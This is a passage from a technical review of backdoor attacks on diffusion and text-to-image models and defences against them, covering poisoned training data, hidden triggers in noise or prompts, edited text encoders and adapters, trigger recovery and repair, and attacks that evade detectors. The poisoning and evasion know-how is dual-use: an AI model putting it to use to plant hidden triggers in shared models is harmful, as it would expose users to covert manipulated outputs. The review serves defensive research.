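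A stricter threshold would catch more of the weak triggers but also reject more clean arrays. With the threshold at one standard deviation above the average instead of three, only 84 per cent of clean arrays pass, and the software has to draw about 19 per cent more arrays to make the same number of images. This is a minor drawback for an operator who draws the noise at random, because each rejection adds a millisecond and a new draw. It is more awkward if a customer has supplied the array and expects a particular picture from it.

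Weakening a trigger also makes the attack less effective. When Sui and colleagues tried fainter Hello Kitty blends, some got past an even stricter threshold, set at the average clean score, but each of these attacks succeeded less than half the time. Sui and colleagues also made their own triggers that almost always pass the test and still work, and they conclude that future defences should not rely on this score.

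### Removing the trigger instead of detecting it

An operator could also skip detection and filter every array. Sui and colleagues tried two image filters on TrojDiff's noise for CIFAR-10, with Mickey Mouse as the target. Gaussian smoothing, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, reduced the attack success rate from 100 to 5 per cent, and a median filter reduced it to 6 per cent. But the filters also damaged ordinary images, which are much more common than attacks. The FID of ordinary images rose from 4.59 to 30.86 with smoothing and to 37.15 with the median filter, compared with 4.63 for the detector. Smoothing makes neighbouring values similar, whereas the network learned to turn independent noise into images.

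Chou and colleagues had found a gentler method by accident while working on BadDiffusion. It leaves the starting noise alone and intervenes during generation. At each step, the noise prediction implies an estimate of the clean image:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

The ordinary generation step can be rewritten as a weighted sum of the current array and this estimate, plus fresh noise:

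x_{t−1} = [√α_t (1−ᾱ_{t−1})/(1−ᾱ_t)] x_t + [√ᾱ_{t−1} β_t/(1−ᾱ_t)] x̂_0 + σ_t z

(The paper prints a minus sign before the second term, but only a plus sign reproduces the ordinary step.) Clipping means limiting x̂_0 to the range of real pixel values before using it, so anything above 1 becomes 1 and anything below −1 becomes −1. Estimates for ordinary images mostly stay within these limits, so clipping changes little.

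Chou and colleagues suggest that clipping weakens the trigger and steers generation back to the ordinary path, but leave the detailed mechanism to later work. The formulas support this suggestion. At the start of a triggered generation, the array contains the trigger at full strength, but a BadDiffusion network includes only about half of it in its noise prediction, so subtracting the prediction leaves the other half. Dividing by √ᾱ_T, about 0.006, then magnifies this remainder about 160 times. Where the trigger has a value of 0.5, the remainder is 0.25 and the estimate of the clean image is near 40, far outside the permitted range.

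This absurd estimate keeps the trigger from fading too fast. The first term of the rewritten step shrinks the array by about 1 per cent at these timesteps, and the second term has to replace what the trigger loses. Clipping cuts the estimate from 40 to 1, which makes the second term too small to do this. After the first 100 of 1,000 steps, a trigger value of 0.5 should still be about 0.49 on the path that the attacker trained, but with clipping it is about 0.2. The array then resembles ordinary noise more than it resembles the poisoned training examples for that timestep, and the network increasingly predicts noise as it would for an ordinary image.

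Chou and colleagues found that clipping had a large effect on CIFAR10 models with the grey box as trigger. At a poison rate of 20 per cent, the MSE between the output and the hat rose from 0.00001 to 0.109, and the structural similarity fell from 1.00 to 0.28. When the target was the box in the corner, the MSE rose from 0.00015 to 0.050 and the similarity fell from 0.996 to 0.33. The quality of ordinary images hardly changed, with FID going from 8.89 to 8.90 for the hat and from 12.86 to 12.99 for the box.

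Clipping evidently did not remove all of the trigger's influence, however. An untouched model without clipping has an MSE of 0.241 to the hat and 0.106 to the corner box, about twice the figures for the backdoored models with clipping, and a similarity of almost zero. For the corner box, the remaining influence grew with the poison rate, and at 70 per cent the similarity with clipping was 0.59. Clipping also leaves the backdoor in the weights, so anyone who runs the model without clipping gets the full effect.

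Chou and colleagues warned that more advanced attacks might withstand this defence, and they later found clipping less effective when they extended the attack to other samplers and other kinds of diffusion model. For deterministic samplers, a possible reason, based on the arithmetic, is that the network has to include the whole trigger in its noise prediction, not half of it, which leaves almost nothing to magnify. The estimate of the clean image then stays close to the normal range, so clipping removes little. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that clipping had no effect on the backdoors it introduced. Clipping takes so little computation that an operator may as well use it, but an operator should not rely on it as a reason to accept a suspect model.

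### Who controls the noise

Testing the noise is only useful if an attacker can put a pattern into it and the defender can inspect it afterwards. Both conditions are less common in practice than in the experiments. Aiken and colleagues argue that attacks through the noise have little practical value because the attacker cannot reach the starting noise of a model on the victim's machine. Sui and colleagues concede that such access may seem impractical at present, but describe two ways it could happen. Tampered hardware could continually add the trigger to the noise, or a company could let customers submit their own noise so that they can reuse an array that produced a picture they liked.

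In the second situation, the company can run the test on every array it receives. It could also avoid the problem by accepting only a seed, the number from which a random generator produces the noise. Customers could then still repeat a picture but could not draw a pattern into the array. Tampered hardware is harder to deal with because the defender has to read the noise after the hardware has altered it. A user of a remote service cannot run the test because they never see the noise.

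The test also doesn't cover image repair, although BadDiffusion's trigger works there. An uploaded photograph does not follow a normal distribution, so the defender has no fixed reference to compare it with, and a trigger such as a pair of eyeglasses looks ordinary in a portrait. Sui and colleagues tested only models that generate images from plain noise, and left models that take a prompt for future work. If the trigger is a word in the prompt, the starting noise is unaltered and the defender has to monitor something else.

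The test's main limitation is that it checks a single request and not the model, so *Diff-Cleanse* (2024) classes it as purely input-level detection. The score depends only on the noise array, so the same noise gets the same score whether or not the model has a backdoor. Someone who downloads a backdoored model and generates ten thousand images from plain noise will see ten or twenty false alarms, about as many as with a clean model. A genuine alarm shows only that somebody supplied unusual noise, which might not have triggered a backdoor in that model.

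## Recovering an unknown trigger from a suspect model

Someone who downloads a model has only its weights, without any suspicious noise to test. If the model has a backdoor, it responds to a particular pattern, which the defender can search for using trigger inversion. The defender keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an arbitrary starting pattern until the model behaves as a backdoored one would. If this works, the defender has evidence that the model has a backdoor and can often see the attacker's target too.

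Trigger recovery comes from work on image classifiers, where a defender can take each label in turn and search for a small pattern that makes the network assign that label to every image. Diffusion models don't output labels, and a defender can't try every possible target image, so the search has to look for a side effect of the backdoor.

### A pattern that comes back at half strength

As a side effect of BadDiffusion, the network's noise prediction at the start of generation includes about half of the trigger. A defender who guesses the right pattern τ, adds it to plain noise ε and runs the network once should therefore get back roughly ε + 0.5τ.

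The first method to use this came from An, Chou and colleagues, in *Elijah*, a paper at the AAAI conference of 2024 whose authors include all three inventors of BadDiffusion. Their program searches for the pattern that minimises

L(τ) = ‖E_ε[ε_θ(ε + τ, T)] − λτ‖

E_ε is the average over many draws of noise, T is the timestep at which generation begins, and λ is the fraction of the trigger that the network should return. An and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on some of their models and kept 0.5, which gave the best detection and agrees with BadDiffusion's formula.

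Averaging many noise predictions makes the trigger visible. In a single prediction, a trigger value of 0.5 adds 0.25 to noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise has a mean of zero and changes with every draw, but the trigger's contribution stays the same. Over 100 draws, the batch size for CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the averaged noise falls to 0.1, while the 0.25 remains. For images of 256 by 256 pixels, GPU memory limited the batch to 20 draws, which leaves a standard deviation of about 0.22.

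The defender searches for the trigger by gradient descent, adjusting the pattern instead of the weights, and needs no images to do so. At each update, the program draws fresh noise, calculates how a small change in each value of the pattern would affect the loss, and moves all the values slightly to reduce the loss. An and colleagues used 100 updates for most models and 10 for latent models and those attacked through deterministic samplers.

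A pattern of zeros also minimises the loss. Without a pattern, the network predicts plain noise, which averages to zero, and λ times a zero pattern is also zero. This is true of any diffusion model, clean or backdoored, so a search that ends at zero has not found a trigger. Elijah's loss has no term to prevent this. The search starts from random values between 0 and 1, and nothing ensures that it reaches the trigger before it reaches zero.

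### When the fraction is unknown

The right λ depends on the attack. It is 0 for TrojDiff, whose network returns none of the trigger, and about 1 for the deterministic-sampler version of VillanDiffusion, whose network returns all of it.

A λ of 1 is especially awkward for a search that uses only timestep T. At that timestep, a clean network receives almost pure noise and has to predict that noise, so it nearly copies its input. If it also copied an added pattern, its output would contain the whole pattern, just as the backdoored network's does, and the defender could not use this output to tell the two apart. In practice, Aiken and colleagues found that Elijah, with its fixed λ of 0.5, recovered nothing from their CIFAR10 models, and that 1.0 worked better.

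Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, found a way to do without λ. The defender drew the noise and therefore knows it, so the program can subtract it from the noise prediction. In a backdoored network that receives the trigger, what remains is some multiple of the trigger. The multiple is unknown, but it is the same for any two draws of noise at the same timestep, so it cancels when one remainder is subtracted from the other:

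L(τ) = ‖[ε_θ(x_1, t) − ε_1] − [ε_θ(x_2, t) − ε_2]‖ − w‖τ‖

The arrays x_1 and x_2 contain the same image and the same pattern τ, but different noise, ε_1 and ε_2. The last term, with a small weight w, rewards larger patterns to discourage the all-zero answer. Mo and colleagues argue that in a clean model no sizeable pattern keeps the two remainders equal, so the search ends with a pattern close to zero despite this reward.

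One criticism of Elijah's value of 0.5 is that it is a compromise between attacks. This criticism is based partly on a figure near 1 for BadDiffusion's fraction at the last timestep. With the usual schedule, the formula gives 0.50, so Elijah's value is right for BadDiffusion. The criticism does hold for the other two attacks.

The defender needs the target image to build x_1 and x_2 but does not know what it is. TERD handles this in two stages. The first stage runs 3,000 updates using only the last 1 per cent of timesteps, where the target makes up so little of the array that random noise can replace it. The second stage runs 1,000 updates, using a fast ten-step sampler to generate an image from the current pattern and treating that image as the target. TERD can then also apply the loss close to timestep 0, where the array is almost entirely the target.

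Both stages were necessary. A detector calibrated only on clean models wrongly flagged two thirds of the clean models when it used the first stage alone. Using only the second stage, it flagged no clean models but missed a sixth of the backdoored ones.

In *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, Truong and Le (2025) go back to Elijah's equation but apply it to more of the generation process. Their method, PureDiffusion, adds the candidate pattern to the starting noise, runs the sampler for a random number of steps up to 50 and compares the noise prediction at that point with the expected multiple of the pattern:

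L(τ) = E_{ε,t} ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − λ_t τ‖²

For BadDiffusion, λ_t is the trigger's coefficient in the shifted noise prediction. In a 1,000-step schedule, it stays close to 0.5 over the first 50 steps, so the extra steps add evidence about the same fraction of the trigger. After 30 passes with this loss, the program refines the pattern for another 500 passes with a second loss. Like TERD's loss, the second one compares the remainders from two draws of noise, but it doesn't reward larger patterns. Truong and Le found that the first loss produces triggers that activate the backdoor more reliably, while the second brings them closer to the attacker's original.

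Neither loss excludes the all-zero pattern, so PureDiffusion, like Elijah, depends on where the search starts. It begins from Gaussian noise.

### Searching through the finished images

A defender can also examine the generated images instead of the noise prediction. *Diff-Cleanse* searches for a pattern that makes these images resemble one another. It adds the pattern to a batch of starting noise, generates complete images and passes them through CLIP, a network that maps similar pictures to similar vectors. The loss is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between these vectors, where a similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way.

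The search will not settle on an all-zero pattern, because the model then still produces its usual varied images. It can, however, settle on other false triggers, because even a clean model has patterns that reduce its output to near-identical black squares or coloured static. *Diff-Cleanse* therefore adds a penalty based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the pixel values of an image are spread. A black square has almost no entropy and random noise has the most, while the pictures an attacker would choose lie in between, so the penalty applies to entropy below 0.1 or above 8.5. Without the penalty, detection accuracy fell from 100 to 65 per cent for BadDiffusion, from 97 to 51 per cent for VillanDiffusion and from 100 to 75 per cent for TrojDiff.

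This search requires no assumption about λ, but each update requires a full run of the sampler. It took 8.4 minutes on one GPU with BadDiffusion's 1,000-step sampler, and two to five minutes with a 50-step sampler. TERD took 11 to 24 minutes on a different GPU, and PureDiffusion took about 40 seconds. These times are short compared with the tens of hours it takes to train a CIFAR-10 model from scratch.

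### From a pattern to a verdict

Every search returns some pattern, even when the model is clean, so the defender still needs a rule for deciding whether the pattern indicates a backdoor.

The most direct way to test a candidate trigger is to generate images with it and check whether the model keeps making the same picture. An and colleagues generate 16 images and calculate the average distance between pairs of them. They also calculate total variation, a measure of how noisy the images are, because a clean model given a strange pattern tends to produce noisy images. In their example, the backdoored model had an average distance of 0.0001 and a total variation of about 2,850, compared with 0.48 and about 4,400 for the clean model.

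If the defender has examples of models backdoored by another attack, they train a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, to separate backdoored models from clean ones. Otherwise, the defender sets a threshold for either number that would flag 5 per cent of known clean models.

*Diff-Cleanse* reports a backdoor if at least half of the images form one cluster, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Its experiments used a looser limit of 0.75 for targets that are a whole class of images, such as horses. A defender would not know in advance which limit applied.

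Mo and colleagues judge the pattern itself instead. For each of its values, they calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between triggered and clean noise. When the trigger only shifts the noise, the divergence for a value τ_i is τ_i²/2, so a shift of 0.5 gives 0.125. They then take the mean and variance of these divergences. A trigger spread over the whole image raises the mean, and a small patch raises the variance. The threshold for each is its average among clean models plus three standard deviations.

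Under this rule, a search that collapses to the all-zero answer indicates a clean model. The rule can also detect a backdoor whose target is a varied set of images, which a similarity test may miss. But the divergence depends on the square of the shift, so a trigger one tenth as strong scores one hundredth as much.

PureDiffusion applies both kinds of rule and reports a backdoor if either is met. Its rule for outputs is met if images made without the pattern differ from one another at least five times as much as images made with it.

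Truong and Le tested the combination of the output test and the pattern test on two difficult cases. When a backdoor had three targets, the output test caught 52 per cent of the backdoored models and the pattern test 97 per cent. When the trigger closely resembled ordinary noise, the output test caught 97 per cent and the pattern test 24 per cent. Together, the tests caught at least 97 per cent in each case.

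However, the reported false alarms do not fit this rule. A clean model passes only if neither test flags it, so combining the tests cannot reduce false alarms. Yet with three targets, the output test cleared 93.2 per cent of clean models, the pattern test 98.8 per cent and the combination 98.9 per cent. The figures must come from different runs or a different rule.

A recovered trigger can also improve the test of starting noise, because the defender now knows which values matter. TERD asks whether an array x is more probable as clean noise or as noise shifted by τ. For a trigger that only shifts the noise, the array is suspicious if

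Σ_i τ_i x_i > ½ Σ_i τ_i²

This is the ideal detector for a known pattern. In tests on 50,000 samples of each kind, it made no errors, and each check took less than three milliseconds. The defender has to find the backdoor first, but can then keep the model in service and reject noise that would activate the backdoor.

### Detection rates in each team's own tests

All four teams tested their methods on BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. On their own collections of models, the first three report almost perfect results:

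| Source | Clean models | Backdoored models | Detection | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | 151 | 296 | 98–100% accuracy | no separate figure |
| Mo and colleagues | 100 | 120 | 100% caught | 0% |
| *Diff-Cleanse* | 177 | 196 | 97–100% accuracy | no separate figure |
| Truong and Le, standard triggers | 100 | 200 in all | 100% caught | 0% |
| Truong and Le, difficult triggers | 100 | 200 in all | 76–98% caught | 0–4% |

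Accuracy is the share of all models, clean and backdoored, that the detector classifies correctly, so it does not show how many errors are false alarms and how many are missed backdoors. An and colleagues used four-fifths of their clean models to train the detector and kept only about 30 for testing, so a single false alarm gives a false-alarm rate of about 3 per cent. When they calibrated the similarity threshold on clean models alone, accuracy was 92 per cent for BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10 and 100 per cent elsewhere.

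TERD raised no false alarms on 100 clean models, but these may be the same 100 that Mo and colleagues used to set its thresholds. Even if they were different, zero false alarms in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

The tests covered a wide range of models. An and colleagues included 13 samplers and three types of diffusion model, and detected TrojDiff triggers as small as 3 by 3 pixels. Mo and colleagues calibrated their detector on CIFAR-10 and applied it unchanged to models that generate larger images of faces, with no errors. A defender can therefore calibrate on small models, which take less compute. *Diff-Cleanse* also covered TrojDiff's varied targets and found them all, although its recovered triggers produced the intended class only 71 to 73 per cent of the time.

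The patterns these searches find often look different from the attacker's trigger. An and colleagues found that several patterns can activate the same backdoor, as did *Diff-Cleanse*. This doesn't harm detection, but a defender can't count on recognising a stop sign or a pair of glasses in the result. The target image is better evidence, and *Diff-Cleanse* notes that without it a defender may hesitate to trust an alarm. The paper also reports that the triggers it recovered activated 90 per cent of BadDiffusion's backdoors on CIFAR-10, compared with 56 per cent for Elijah's.

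### Less obvious triggers and lower poison rates

Elijah did much worse when other teams tested it. In Mo and colleagues' experiments, it caught 22 per cent of BadDiffusion models and wrongly flagged 32 per cent of clean ones when calibrated only on clean models. With a trained classifier, it flagged every TrojDiff model but also every clean one. *Diff-Cleanse* confirmed its perfect score on BadDiffusion, but found an accuracy of 62 per cent for VillanDiffusion with deterministic samplers on CIFAR-10 and 50 per cent for latent models. The poor result with deterministic samplers is what one would expect if λ should have been about 1.

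Truong and Le then ran both earlier methods beside their own. They used two groups of triggers on CIFAR-10 models. The standard group had the usual boxes and a small stop sign, and the difficult group had pictures such as warning signs and a larger stop sign. Each cell below gives the share of backdoored models caught, then the share of clean models wrongly flagged:

| Attack and triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
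|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, standard | 89% / 53% | 96% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| BadDiffusion, difficult | 25% / 50% | 12% / 0% | 93% / 0% |
| TrojDiff, standard | 43% / 13% | 93% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| TrojDiff, difficult | 16% / 17% | 65% / 0% | 98% / 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, standard | 12% / 40% | 89% / 4% | 100% / 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, difficult | 8% / 32% | 6% / 14% | 76% / 4% |

TERD's result for the difficult BadDiffusion triggers is the most troubling in practice. It missed 88 per cent of the backdoors but raised no false alarms, so a defender would have had good reason to trust it.

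The triggers that are difficult to recover are easy to see. A warning sign is as conspicuous as a grey box, and the attackers had made no effort to evade detection. It is also hard to predict which triggers will be difficult. In ordinary diffusion models, all three methods recovered a working trigger when the original was a picture of a house. When the original was a tree and the target was a hat, TERD's pattern never produced the hat and Elijah's produced it half the time. Recovery also depends on the target. With the same warning sign as trigger, TERD's pattern worked in 97 per cent of attempts when the target was a cat and in none when it was a hat.

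Triggers were also harder to recover at low poison rates. Truong and Le planted backdoors with the small stop sign and the hat at rates from 10 to 50 per cent. At about 10 per cent, neither Elijah nor TERD reconstructed a trigger that worked well. PureDiffusion's reconstructed patterns still worked well, though less reliably than at higher rates. In the BadDiffusion experiments, a rate of 10 per cent was already enough for near-exact copies of the target, so an attacker can have a working backdoor at a rate where trigger recovery fails or becomes less reliable.

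This appears to contradict Mo and colleagues, who report perfect detection at poison rates from 2 to 20 per cent. The disagreement may be partly because the two teams measured different things. To detect a backdoor, TERD only needs to recover a pattern that differs enough from zero, even if that pattern is too inaccurate to produce the target. This difference cannot explain the failures on difficult triggers, because Truong and Le did measure detection there.

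Each new method in this series beats its predecessors on models that its inventors chose, so PureDiffusion's figures deserve the same caution as the earlier ones. Lin and colleagues also found in their benchmark that current defences, including Elijah, have limited performance.

The first three teams also tested their defences against attackers who know how they work. An and colleagues added their own removal loss to the attack, and the backdoor failed to form. It also failed to form when they trained the shift only from the second step of generation, to evade a search of the first step. When Mo and colleagues weakened the trigger to a tenth of its strength, TERD detected fewer TrojDiff models, but the backdoor badly damaged ordinary images. *Diff-Cleanse* still detected backdoors after the attacker had trained the network to respond more similarly to clean and triggered noise. These results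 suggested that a backdoor could not be both effective and hard to find.

Later attacks have weakened that conclusion. *UIBDiffusion* (2024) reports a hard-to-see trigger that both Elijah and TERD miss. Mo and colleagues did not test poison rates below 2 per cent because they expected such attacks to fail. However, *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) reports backdoors that succeed more than 85 per cent of the time at a rate of 0.5 per cent and evade current defences.

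### Removing the backdoor

Someone who finds a backdoor can discard the model or, if it is worth keeping, use the recovered trigger to repair it. Further training on clean images is not enough to remove the backdoor. When An and colleagues tried this with 10 per cent of the original data, the attack success rate stayed close to 100 per cent. Clean images never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the network's response to it.

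They repair the model by retraining it with the recovered trigger, using a frozen copy as a reference. The first loss term trains the model so that its noise prediction with the trigger matches the copy's prediction without it. A second term keeps the response to plain noise unchanged, and a third is the ordinary training loss, on either 10 per cent of the real images or the same number generated by the model. Both sources worked equally well, so the defender needs no original data. The attack success rate fell to zero within five epochs.

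The repair needed the ordinary training loss. Without it, 20 updates disabled the attacker's trigger, but a new search found another pattern that still produced the target. A defender should therefore repeat the search after a repair.

*Diff-Cleanse* removes parts of the network instead. It estimates how much each channel, a group of weights that produces one feature map, contributes to the network's response to triggered noise and to clean noise. It then deletes the 1 to 2 per cent of channels in each layer whose contributions differ most, and trains the remaining network for 40 epochs on 3,000 to 6,000 generated images. A general pruning method, which deletes the channels that matter least for ordinary images, had to delete 5 to 13 per cent to remove the backdoor. The targeted method worked even when the recovered trigger seldom activated the backdoor, which is useful because many recovered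 triggers are imperfect.

Both repairs reduce image quality somewhat. For retraining, An and colleagues report an average rise in FID of 3 per cent, ranging from a fall of 31 per cent for latent face models to a rise of 17 per cent for CIFAR-10 models with deterministic samplers. For pruning, the rise was 2.8 to 4.1, apparently in FID points rather than per cent. If the pruned CIFAR-10 models started near the FID of 8 that Chou and colleagues measured for several backdoored models, that rise would be 35 to 50 per cent. Pruning therefore seems to reduce image quality more, but the two teams measured FID with different numbers of images (2,048 and 10,000) and attacked their models in different ways.

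### What the defender has to know or assume

All these searches need the weights, because the program has to calculate how a change in the pattern affects the network's output. *Diff-Cleanse* calls its search "black box", but it too calculates gradients through the whole sampler. Truong and Le describe a version for defenders who see only the intermediate results of generation. To measure λ_t, the defender plants a second backdoor in a copy of the suspect model, which requires at least the ability to fine-tune the model. An auditor who can only send requests to a company's service cannot do this.

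The defender also has to guess how the attacker poisoned the model. PureDiffusion uses a different formula for λ_t for each of the three attacks, and a defender who has only the downloaded model does not know which to use. TERD and Diff-Cleanse depend less on knowing the attack, but Diff-Cleanse still matched the sampler to the attack in its experiments. It used the original 1,000-step sampler for BadDiffusion and a 50-step deterministic one for the others. Since BadDiffusion's backdoor hardly works with deterministic samplers, a defender would have to run the search with both samplers.

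The search also assumes that one fixed pattern activates the backdoor when added to any starting noise. It combines results from many draws of noise and finds only what they have in common, so a trigger that changed form each time would leave no single pattern to recover. The tests of output similarity assume that the triggered images resemble one another, which is less true of TrojDiff's varied horse images than of a single fixed image.

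A trigger is harder to recover from a model that generates images by class, because the backdoor may affect only one class. Aiken and colleagues point out that the defender then has to repeat the search for every class and inspect the results by hand. A traffic-sign model with 40 classes would require 40 searches.

A text-to-image model accepts any prompt, so there is no list of classes to go through. Wang and colleagues note that TERD, Diff-Cleanse and PureDiffusion are for models that generate images without a prompt. If the trigger is a word, a search for a pattern in the noise can converge to zero even though the model has a backdoor.

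## Triggers made of words and the weights they change

Most attacks on text-to-image models put the trigger in the prompt, because it is the one input that every user supplies. The software normally draws the starting noise itself, so an attacker can rarely add a pattern to it.

A word trigger can be a letter from another alphabet, an invisible character, an invented word or an ordinary phrase such as "beautiful cat". The choice affects who is likely to activate the backdoor. Hardly anyone types a Cyrillic "o" in an English prompt by accident, so the attacker has to get it into the prompt some other way. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) suggests using a malicious prompt-improvement tool or spreading ready-made prompts online. The attacker may also type the trigger, for example to get pornographic images past a filter that checks prompts. Victims may type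 "beautiful cat" without any prompting from the attacker, but a tester might also type it.

An attacker can redirect the trigger at several points between the prompt and the image. The first is the dictionary, which holds a vector for each token the model knows. The others are the text encoder, the key and value matrices of cross-attention, and the rest of the denoising network.

### The text encoder

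Struppek and colleagues altered only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4, a component with about 123 million parameters. When a prompt contains the trigger, the altered encoder produces nearly the same vectors that the original encoder would produce for a hidden prompt chosen by the attacker. The unaltered denoising network then generates an image that matches the hidden prompt. In one example, replacing a single Latin "o" with a Cyrillic one in a prompt for boats on a lake produces pictures of the singer Rick Astley. The two letters look the same but have different Unicode numbers, so they are converted into different tokens.

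The same method can add a single attribute, such as a black-and-white style or a hat on a person, while the rest of the picture still follows the prompt. Emojis and whole words also work as triggers.

To measure success, Struppek and colleagues compared the vectors for triggered prompts with those for the hidden prompt. The cosine similarity averaged 0.89 over five altered encoders, compared with 0.22 for the original encoder. The triggered images also matched the hidden prompt about as well as images a clean model made from that prompt. On ordinary prompts, the altered and original encoders had a similarity of 0.98, and FID rose only from 17.05 to 17.54.

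The encoder behaves normally on ordinary prompts because the attacker trains it to. When Struppek and colleagues left out the loss term that keeps it close to the original encoder, the similarity on ordinary prompts fell to 0.27 and FID rose to 155, which made the model too poor for any user to accept.

Struppek and colleagues planted 32 hidden prompts in one text encoder, each with its own trigger character, and the triggers still reliably produced the intended content. They then put this encoder into an image search system without further changes, and the trigger characters retrieved images close to the hidden prompts. Developers reuse text encoders in many products, so a backdoor in one can spread beyond image generation.

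A hidden prompt usually replaces the user's entire request, which makes the attack conspicuous once it happens. For some prompts, though, swapping one letter left traces of the original request, and the attacker had to swap more letters to remove them.

### The whole denoising network

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) introduces BadT2I, an attack that trains the denoising network, which has about 860 million parameters, on poisoned pairs of images and captions and leaves the text encoder unchanged. The main trigger is a zero-width space, an invisible character that the text encoder still registers.

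The poisoned image-caption pairs depend on what the attacker wants the model to produce. To make the model add a patch to its pictures, the attacker pastes the patch onto training images and puts the trigger in their captions. To make it draw cats instead of dogs, the attacker takes pictures of cats, changes "cat" to "dog" in the captions and adds the trigger.

Success varied widely with the target. Using image classifiers trained for the purpose, Zhai and colleagues measured these rates:

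- **A patch in the upper left corner:** 88.5 to 98.8 per cent for three different patches.
- **A replaced object:** 65.8 per cent for dogs that should become cats and 73.0 per cent for motorbikes that should become bicycles.
- **A changed style:** 60.1 to 75.7 per cent for black-and-white photographs, watercolours and oil paintings.

Ordinary images hardly changed in quality. The FID was between 12.75 and 13.44, compared with 12.97 for the original model.

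With the trigger present, "puppy" produced a kitten even though "puppy" did not appear in the training captions, so the model learned more than a substitution of one word for another. In the attention maps for the cat backdoor, the trigger had its highest weights at the nose, whiskers and ears, the features that distinguish a cat from a dog. For the patch backdoor, its highest weights were where the patch appeared. The trigger therefore seems to work through cross-attention much as an ordinary descriptive word does.

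Zhai and colleagues also tried the phrase "I love diffusion" as a trigger. At first, the patch appeared even when a prompt contained only some of these words. They fixed this by training the model to ignore incomplete versions of the phrase. An attacker who uses common words as a trigger has to add this training, because otherwise users will keep setting off the backdoor with only part of the phrase.

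Ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably remove the backdoor. After 10,000 further training steps on normal pictures, the triggered patch still closely resembled the target, with an MSE of 0.068. Fine-tuning on normal pictures removed the backdoor quickly when some captions began with the trigger, which is where the attacker had put it. When the trigger appeared at random places in the captions, the backdoor weakened only gradually. As with visual triggers, effective repair depends on knowing the trigger, but its position in the caption also matters.

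### A few photographs with the wrong label

Personalisation normally teaches a model a new subject from a few photographs and a word for it. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) turned this into an attack by using photographs that don't match the phrase. Four to six pictures of one dog, tied to the phrase "beautiful car", are enough to make the model draw that dog when asked for a beautiful car. This method reproduces a specific object or, potentially, a specific politician, whereas BadT2I's replacement could be any cat.

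The result depends heavily on which personalisation technique the attacker uses. Textual Inversion adds a new entry to the dictionary and learns a vector for it, a list of 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion v1, but leaves the denoising network unchanged. In tests with phrases made of an invented word plus "car" or "fridge", the attack succeeded 99 to 100 per cent of the time for all five target objects. Without the phrase, the new vector never enters the model, so models with this backdoor still drew the object requested in ordinary prompts at least 99 per cent of the time on average.

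DreamBooth uses words already in the dictionary and trains the denoising network instead. Its success rate was between 44 and 100 per cent, and the damage to ordinary prompts was severe. When Huang and colleagues asked these models for a backpack without using the trigger, only 9 per cent of the pictures showed one on average. For a dog, the figure was 43 per cent. Anyone who tried a few everyday prompts would notice that something was wrong. The researchers attribute the uneven success to a conflict between two meanings, because the network has already learned what a car looks like and the attacker trains it to draw a dog for nearly the same words.

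Textual Inversion is the more serious threat, but it works only if the phrase "beautiful car" is a single entry in the dictionary that comes with the model. A prompt for a "beautiful red car" presumably does not contain that entry and so gives an ordinary car. Huang and colleagues consider the added entry hard to find because the dictionary has tens of thousands of others and the defender does not know which is new. However, a defender who has the base model can find it with a simple program that compares the two dictionaries.

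### The key and value matrices

*EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) plants a backdoor without any training data. It calculates new values for the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers and changes no other weights. In Stable Diffusion v1.5 these matrices hold 19.2 million parameters, or 2.2 per cent of the denoising network, and the edit takes about a second.

Each of these matrices, W, multiplies a text vector c. After the edit, the vector of the trigger, c_tr, has to give nearly the result that the vector of the target, c_ta, gave before. If each phrase is a single vector, subtracting the original matrix from the paper's solution leaves

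ΔW = W(c_ta − c_tr) c_trᵀ / (‖c_tr‖² + λ)

where λ is a penalty on large changes. If ‖c_tr‖² is 99 and λ is 1, the edit moves the trigger's output 99 per cent of the way to the target's. A text vector at right angles to c_tr gives exactly the same output as before.

The vector for "cat" is not at right angles to the one for "beautiful cat", so the edit can also affect prompts for ordinary cats. In a test where "beautiful cat" was meant to produce a gun, "beautiful" or "cat" alone could also trigger the backdoor. Wang and colleagues prevent this by requiring each separate word to keep its old output. This changes the row vector on the right of the formula, but ΔW is still a column times a row, so its rank is one. If a phrase contributes several vectors, the rank can be as high as the number of vectors.

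An image classifier recognised a zebra in all 1,000 images generated with the prompt "a photo of a beautiful cat". FID rose only from 16.16 to 16.29. With five backdoors in one model, the success rate was still 99.5 per cent, though each additional backdoor increased the effect on ordinary images. After a user trained the model for a further 1,500 steps, the trigger still worked in up to 80 or 90 per cent of attempts (the paper gives both figures).

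Another example turns stop signs into speed limit signs. If a company used such a model to produce extra training pictures for a traffic sign recognition system, and nobody looked at the pictures, the system could learn to confuse the two signs.

The perfect score comes from one pair of animals and one short prompt. The attack did much worse at turning dogs into cats in the benchmark by Lin and colleagues.

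### A separate adapter

All these attacks require the victim to install an altered version of some part of the model. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the backdoor in a LoRA adapter instead, so the victim can keep a base model from a trusted source. The attack, MasqLoRA, adds low-rank updates to both the text encoder and the denoising network. The adapter has 28 million parameters for Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 210 million for SDXL.

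The adapter also works as described. In the main experiment it draws attractive cars, but the trigger "cool car" produces a cat, a dog or a plane, depending on the version. The attack's success rate, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 99.8 per cent for Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 99.6 per cent for SDXL.

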